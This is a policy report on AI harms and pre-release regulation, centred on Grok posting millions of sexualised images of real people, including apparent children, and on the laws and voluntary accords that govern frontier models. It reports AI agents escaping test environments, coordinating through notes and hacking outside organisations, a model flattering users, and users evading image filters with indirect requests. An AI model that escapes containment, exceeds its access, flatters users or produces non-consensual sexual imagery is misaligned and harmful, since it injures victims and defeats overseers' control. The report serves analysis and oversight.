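Users could type something like "put her in a bikini" under a photograph, and Grok would post the result without needing a jailbreak. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, argues that xAI therefore can't claim the misuse was unforeseeable.

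At first X left the feature on and warned its users. On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Around 9 January X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The first restriction took about 11 days and the second 16, although xAI had shown in July that it could switch off the whole chatbot within a day.

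The companies had few safeguards beforehand. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X compared images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, but a new image made by Grok has no existing fingerprint to match.

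### Why the social network made it worse

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that people usually had to take to make and share a sexualised fake before Grok: find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the fake in private, and post it. On X, one public reply replaces all four steps, because the tool and usually the photograph are already there.

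This removes almost all the work of making each image. If the four steps took 20 minutes and a reply takes 20 seconds (both figures are invented), someone can make 180 images in an hour instead of three.

In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that tagged Grok and found that 95% were replies, nearly all to other people's posts. A fake image on a specialist forum mainly reaches strangers, but one in a reply can do more harm because it can reach the victim's friends and colleagues.

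Every result also shows other users what to type. Suppose 1,000 people each make an image unprompted, and each image inspires r more on average. The total is then

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

The total is 2,000 images if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the growth continues until something else stops it. With a private tool, r is probably close to zero because nobody else sees the results. The surge after Musk's post fits this pattern, but the editing feature was also new that week, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the growth came from imitation.

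The image episode combines misuse with amplification. Users set out to sexualise people without their consent, and X made the images more frequent and more widely seen. This is amplification in the broad sense, not the statistical kind that Zhao and colleagues measured in trained models. The July posts were an unintended consequence, at least by xAI's account, but X spread them too.

Grok's marginal risk came mostly from this combination. Tools for undressing people in photographs were already easy to get, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that some image models can learn to depict a particular person from as few as 20 photographs. So Grok gave a determined abuser little new ability. But in a few days it posted far more sexualised images than the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted at its peak in 2023. The comparison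 is rough, since a video takes more work to make than a picture.

### Counting the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the eleven days from 29 December. It counted images as sexualised if they showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

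With the help of AI, CCDH put 12,995 of the images in this category, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled the result up:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = about 3.0 million

The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000, or 1%, either way. The estimate for children relies on far fewer images, so it is proportionally less precise, with a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000, or roughly 20% either way.

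Misclassification could matter more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a news report on the study, gives CCDH's classifier an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that were sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the classifier caught). If both were 95%, the false alarms and misses would cancel out. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the errors were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses.

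Two other groups counted separately, with different classifiers and definitions.

| Count | Period | Images classified | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Eleven days from 29 December | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

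Conger and colleagues applied their share to the 4.4 million images and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire, which is close to the newspaper's share. The claim that Grok posted millions of sexualised images is therefore well supported.

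The figure for children is less certain. Bouchaud checked the youngest-looking people by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Bouchaud's rate would still give about 7,000 images, instead of 23,000. Most of Bouchaud's sample came from before the surge, and both Bouchaud and CCDH had to judge age by appearance.

The three million figure counts images rather than victims, and one person may appear in many of them. CCDH's definition would include an image a woman asked Grok to make of herself in a swimsuit, but it would leave out some abuse, such as using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, an example AI Forensics gives.

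These counts leave out what people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, where the results could be much more explicit. On a dark-web forum, researchers found topless images of girls that users said they had made with Grok, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026).

### What continued after the restrictions

The restrictions on X helped. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by mid-January. It objected that limiting the ability to subscribers had made it a paid feature instead of removing it. X was also slow to remove existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

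Fontana and colleagues collected two million of Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. In 1,526 of these, or about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of those cases the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented.

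This 3% can't be compared with CCDH's 65%, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. The figure also relies on one person's review, because they wanted to limit how many people saw the material. But it shows that abuse continued for weeks after X announced its fix.

Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis, but users had found ways around this restriction. Conger and colleagues found that it still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the later study, only 5.2% of the abusive conversations involved a request for swimwear. Many more users asked for small changes, such as open buttons or a transparent dress. A filter that looks for banned words in one message will miss many of these requests, so an effective filter would need to consider the photograph, the earlier messages and the finished image together.

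### Investigations, lawsuits and blocks

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. On the same day, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom is checking whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). This duty resembles a pre-release safety requirement, but it applies to the platform rather than the model.

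On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It could investigate images posted on X, but might be unable to act on the same images made in Grok's app because the Act gives it limited power over standalone chatbots.

Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, partly because X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open on 14 October, with no finding. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

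The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal documents on Grok, then opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect that week. She doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. She argues that if the Commission can't act on child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, it will struggle with disputed harms such as disinformation.

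As in Britain, the rules for the platform do not fully cover the chatbot. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's own website and app. The Commission may be able to narrow this gap, since in August it brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules as a very large search engine, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

Enforcement has also met political opposition. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is supporting Musk's attempt to overturn a separate €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X over transparency. In the United States, California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. Plaintiffs have since sued the company, alleging that it trained Grok on child abuse images and left out standard safeguards.

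French prosecutors opened an investigation on 2 January. By March they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. On 6 January, X's head of product had posted that the site had just recorded its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

X announced its main restriction within two days of the blocks in Asia and the opening of the British case, before either Ofcom or the Commission had reached a ruling. Public pressure and the threat of losing access to whole countries may therefore have done more to stop the images than any legal ruling.

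### What a test before release would have caught

A safety test before release would have caught some of these failures much more easily than others.

| Failure | How it arose | Would a routine test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about South Africa, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the instructions | No, if the person making the change skipped the test |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Update to a released chatbot | Probably, but only if xAI tested the update |
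| Undressing on request, December 2025 | New image-editing feature | Almost certainly |
| Rapid imitation, January 2026 | Public use of the feature | No, but a small first rollout might have shown it |
| Gradual sexualised edits, early 2026 | Users working around the restrictions | Partly, if testers tried whole conversations |

Testing the original model would not have prevented the July posts, because the fault came from instructions that xAI changed later. The company would have had to repeat its tests with every update and include realistic threads from X, since the old instructions affected how Grok read other people's posts. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update didn't cover flattery, which was the update's fault, but antisemitism is a much more obvious thing to test for. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay from the same social network in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler in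 less than a day.

The May incident needed a different safeguard, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to the instructions.

A tester could have found the image fault in a few minutes. If Grok complied with even half of such requests, the chance of it refusing ten in a row would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. The problem was also visible without testing, because users had been making these requests in public throughout December. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, which commits companies to identify risks from child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images.

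A rule that only required xAI to run tests might therefore have changed nothing. To stop the launch, the rule would also have needed to set a pass mark, such as refusing nearly all requests to sexualise a photograph of a real person. A test of the model alone would still have underestimated the harm, because so much of it came from posting the images publicly.

### Responsibility and free expression

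X says that people who make illegal images are responsible for them. It says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that its rules apply however a user produces an image. This position has some merit, because users chose their targets and, in the study by Fontana and colleagues, nine people accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Suspending their accounts quickly might have prevented many of the images.

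But punishing users comes after the harm. Grok makes the picture and posts it from its own account, so X, unlike a camera maker or an ordinary web host, can check every image before anyone sees it.

PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk also accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech. The worry about government power is reasonable, since Turkey banned Grok in July 2025 for insulting its president, which has nothing to do with protecting private people from abuse. Blocking a whole service also takes away its legitimate uses, and earlier research found that people on X mostly used Grok to look things up, check facts and argue.

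The objection is much weaker against a narrow rule that stops Grok from sexualising photographs of real people without their consent. Under that rule, users can still express any opinion about those people in words, and adult pictures of invented characters aren't affected.

The hardest cases involve satire. Donald Trump was the third most frequent named target in the study by Fontana and colleagues, and one user asked Grok to put him in a gothic bunny costume. Many people would regard that as political mockery, which free societies usually protect. But an exception for public figures would leave actresses and singers unprotected, and the two most frequent targets were both female entertainers. An exception only for politicians would still let people use sexualised images to humiliate women in politics.

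## Laws and government reviews: what must be done before release

Regulators acted against Grok only after it had posted huge numbers of sexualised images, and they mostly had to use laws written for online platforms. Governments have also begun to write rules for frontier models. As of December 2026, developers do not need official approval to release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union. American rules require developers to disclose their safety work, while the EU also requires them to test their models and reduce the risks. Legislators in California and New York each passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban took effect.

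### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview. The announcement had alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to minimise AI regulation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners could use the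 model to secure critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing.

None of this is compulsory for developers. The order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale points out in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and that developers still decide when to release. A company can therefore comply without testing its model, publishing anything or showing that the model is safe.

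Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to partners, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another 60 days, the government would have seen it up to 90 days before the public did.

The test is also limited to hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or one that flattered its users as GPT-4o did, would not qualify unless it was good at hacking.

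Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary nature a fiction. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Both could be right, since a large government contractor may feel obliged to take part while a company without such contracts can ignore the order.

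### The cancelled signing and the race with China

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

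Trump called off the signing that day. He said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory. But Lennett quotes the draft, under which developers "would be able to" provide access, and reports that it also ruled out licensing. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea, so the lobbying probably changed mainly the length of the review.

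Vice President J.D. Vance said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

The argument from competition between nations is that a safety rule that only one country adopts can make the world less safe, even if the rule works perfectly at home. A country with better AI may gain a military and economic advantage that others find hard to reverse, especially once their companies and governments depend on its systems. If only one country delays its models, its rivals can use that time to get ahead. The country that takes the lead might then care less about safety, or use AI to entrench an authoritarian government.

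The American lead is also short enough that a review before release could use up much of it. AISI estimated that in July 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. If the lead is four months, a 90-day delay would use up about three quarters of it, and a 30-day delay about a quarter.

However, those losses are in how soon people can use a model, not in how soon a company can build the next one. If the company keeps working during each review, a four-month lead shrinks to three months and stays there. The loss grows with every release only if the review also delays development.

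AI companies also argued that Chinese firms faced no equivalent requirements. WilmerHale, by contrast, considers the American order much less prescriptive than China's rules. Since 2023, China has required security assessments of many chatbots before public release. Those assessments deal largely with political content, so the companies have a point about tests for dangerous abilities, but Chinese developers cannot release whatever they like.

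A more basic reply is that an insecure model can weaken the country that built it. Trump's order reflects this concern, pairing the strength that AI brings with "new national security considerations". A publicly released hacking model is available to foreign attackers as well as American businesses. If a foreign government steals the weights, it also gains much of the lead without paying for the research. Vance himself promised in Paris to protect American AI from theft and misuse. A country's own models can also attack its companies by accident, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

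The competition argument is therefore a strong objection to a long national halt in development, but a weak one to a short review that lets development continue. It is little help in deciding how short a review can be and still be useful. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, but OpenAI's security researchers traced it back to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another. A 30-day review that began in May could have ended before the behaviour became obviously dangerous.

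### Government testers and the unpublished framework

The government was already testing models before the order. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, the government had renegotiated similar 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

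CAISI can test models before and after public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that CAISI can test in classified settings. Outside testers rarely get that much access. But the agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so developers don't have to act on a bad result.

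In August, the White House presented leading AI companies with the framework that the June order had called for. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the framework's contents from reports and people familiar with the process.

The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Testing at that stage is more realistic, but it leaves less time to fix what the reviewers find and comes after most internal use.

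During the review, the company would keep the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access. This could reduce the danger from internal use, which a check before public release usually misses. Limiting access would also strengthen the competition argument, because engineers who lose their best model for a month may build its successor more slowly.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, even though the case for testing before release is strongest for models that nobody can recall. One practical explanation is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But the framework also excludes American open models, whose developers could take part. Some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Vance had warned in Paris that established companies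 might want safety rules for their own benefit, and a framework that only those companies have read raises the same suspicion.

The secrecy has some justification, because a published hacking test could end up in a model's training data and details of what the NSA looks for might help attackers. But the government could keep the test questions secret while publishing who is covered, how long a review lasts and who decides. On 9 September a coalition brought together by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to release the framework, arguing that a federal process for reviewing frontier models must be public and that the government should develop it transparently (ARI, 2026).

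Some members of Congress want more than publication. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory evaluations run by the Energy Department. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would assign the evaluations to a civilian agency.

### The September Accord

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, Trump brought technology executives to the White House on 29 September. He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). A later White House statement lists xAI's parent, SpaceX, instead of xAI.

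The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Under the Accord, auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The June order largely leaves this out and focuses on how well a model can hack. The companies that signed the Accord also promised to try to stop their systems from accessing other systems "in unintended ways". The audits might catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but not necessarily a model that works exactly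 as intended and is very useful to criminals.

In December the companies agreed on dates for several safety measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

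The Accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish, and none of its deadlines is tied to a release. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, launch a new model the next morning and still meet its commitment. The dates make it easier to check whether companies are keeping their promises, but they don't make the Accord a safety requirement that must be met before release.

### California and New York

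In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, but it did not become law. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have banned release if an unreasonable risk remained.

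Critics objected that "unreasonable" was too vague and that a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a model, especially an open-weight one. Supporters replied that courts routinely hold other businesses to a standard of reasonable care. That is a fair answer for familiar products, but nobody had established what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so a cautious developer might have withheld models that were safe enough.

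Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size and cost could give people a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so size can't have been the decisive problem. The more important change was that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, contains no ban on release.

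Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns.

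SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it turns a company's published promises into legal duties. A developer that promises to test for a danger before every release can be fined for skipping the test, while a promise only to "consider" a pause commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such wording in company frameworks, and SB 53 may encourage it, because a vague promise is harder to break.

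New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended text drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates a state office to oversee the companies.

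Even these lighter laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to counter state regulation of AI.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

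A provider that finds a serious risk has to reduce it, not just disclose it, but the Act doesn't state how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The companies set their own criteria for "acceptable", and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release.

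The Commission can, however, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. For an open-weight model, such an order would usually come too late.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What is due before release | Who can stop a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers of models with strong hacking ability, if they choose | Nothing compulsory; up to 30 days of government access | Only the developer | None |
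| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Nothing tied to a release | Only the developer | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, tests and reasonable safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | A court, at the attorney general's request | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, and a report by the time of release | Nobody under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |
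| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Nobody under this law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction and security | The Commission, by restriction or withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

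The maximum penalties for a large company differ widely. Suppose a developer has revenue of $30 billion a year and spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model. The EU could fine it up to $900 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and a company of this size would probably worry more about publicity or losing a contract than about that fine.

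### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big enforcement cases concern models still in testing. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI.

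The choice of laws makes sense because the Hugging Face attack came nowhere near the scale of a catastrophic risk under SB 53. That law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A public nuisance claim doesn't require a catastrophe, and the unfair competition law lets the state sue over misleading statements and breaches of other laws.

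Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were under strict control, then, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran and what it counted as a loss of control.

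*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by supplying little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the accusation is true, it shows a weakness in disclosure laws, because companies hold most of the evidence about whether their disclosures are complete.

No court has yet ruled on any of these claims. Bonta criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments, but testers have to do this to learn what a model can do, and CAISI often works with models without safeguards too. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI ran dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, without adequate monitoring. A court order requiring better containment could improve safety, but one requiring every safeguard to stay on could make testing worse.

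The state is seeking an injunction as well as penalties, so a court could impose conditions on how OpenAI develops and tests its models, which SB 53 does not do. But those conditions would come after an attack and apply to only one company.

### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It was asking about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

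By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

However, the companies may not have broken the AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in an evaluation, which seems to fall under the exemption.

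The Act requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could reasonably argue that this duty would mean little if all development were exempt. Its July 2025 guidelines also treat later versions built on the same large training run as one model. If an experimental model shared that run with a model already on sale, the Commission could also argue that both were on the market.

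The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach real systems, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. Timing could also complicate enforcement, because the Hugging Face attack happened in July and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

Some exemption is reasonable because a university or small company should be able to experiment with a model without first meeting all the duties of a company that sells one, and developers need freedom to find dangerous abilities before release. Those reasons are much weaker when a model can break into other people's computers during an experiment. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Commission could not fine a company for letting a dangerous model escape during tests, even though it could fine the company for releasing that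 model untested.

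## The cost of delay: calculations that weigh capability gains against risk

Testing a model before release also delays any good it would do. People who put capability first argue that this delay usually does more harm than the tests prevent, and that governments and companies overlook that harm because its victims are hard to see.

The argument against delay is strongest in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If better AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, each month of delay would mean 50,000 more deaths, and nobody could identify the people who would have been saved. Drug regulators have to face the families of people harmed by a drug they approved, but they rarely hear from the families of people who would have lived if a good drug had been approved a year earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes losing his father to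 a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still argues for slowing down.

Education is another example. In a randomised trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot raised pupils' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short programme. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also lists faster scientific discovery, new businesses and better defence against hackers among the benefits AI already brings.

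How much a late release delays these benefits depends on what else is holding them up. If a research team would start a clinical trial the day it found a promising drug, finding the drug a month later means patients get it a month later, however long the trial takes. If the trial would have had to wait another year for funding anyway, finding the drug a month later doesn't delay treatment. Developers can also give researchers early access while the public waits, as Anthropic does for approved biologists.

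### When a delay pays

A delay is worth having if

Δp × L > B

where Δp is how much the delay lowers the probability of a serious harm, L is the loss if that harm happens, and B is the benefit forgone by waiting. This is the same comparison as for the biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4, with lost time as the cost.

Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $13 billion a year, so delaying its release by six weeks would forgo about $1.5 billion. (All figures in this example are invented.) Suppose the model could also cause a loss of $500 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the probability of that loss by more than 1.5 / 500, or 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how this threshold changes when either the forgone benefit or the possible loss is ten times larger or smaller.

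| Benefit forgone | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $500 billion | Loss of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |
| $1.5 billion | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| $15 billion | 30 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |

Two people who disagree this much about the benefit and the loss could therefore set thresholds 10,000 times apart before discussing how much the delay reduces the risk.

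That reduction depends on how good the tests are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause the $500 billion loss. Six weeks of testing is worth the wait if the tests would catch the flaw 40% of the time, which lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, but not if they would catch it only 20% of the time, which lowers the risk by 0.2 points. Even when a model is very dangerous, a delay isn't justified if nobody uses the time to make it safer. OpenAI could have spent months rerunning its tests on GPT-4o without discovering the flattery.

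The benefit lost by delaying a release is also easy to overstate. People can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it.

A company that did this calculation for itself would delay less often than society would want. Suppose it would earn $1 billion of the $1.5 billion and is worth $100 billion. It can't lose more than it is worth, so on financial grounds it would delay only if doing so cut the risk by more than 1 percentage point, over three times the threshold for society as a whole.

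The rule treats a certain loss of $1.5 billion as no worse than a 0.3% chance of losing $500 billion. That makes sense for a government or insurer that takes many such gambles and can absorb an occasional bad result, but less sense if a single bad result would be permanent.

### A benefit that only a trial could establish

The benefit of a new system may be unknown until somebody tests it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

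In a country where 8,000 of the women screened each year have breast cancer, a gain of 6.7 percentage points would mean about 540 more cancers caught at screening. Waiting another year to introduce the system could therefore do harm. The gain may look bigger than it is, because AI would also raise the detection rate by finding tumours that would never have made anyone ill. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better sign of benefit. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

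Half of the women in the trial received AI-supported screening, so the test didn't withhold the benefit from everyone. The trial also gave hospitals a reason to adopt the system. American hospitals had adopted an older kind of mammogram software on much weaker evidence after regulators approved it in 1998. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without such software and found that it did not improve accuracy, so patients would have lost nothing if hospitals had waited for proof.

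### RAND's case for releasing imperfect cars

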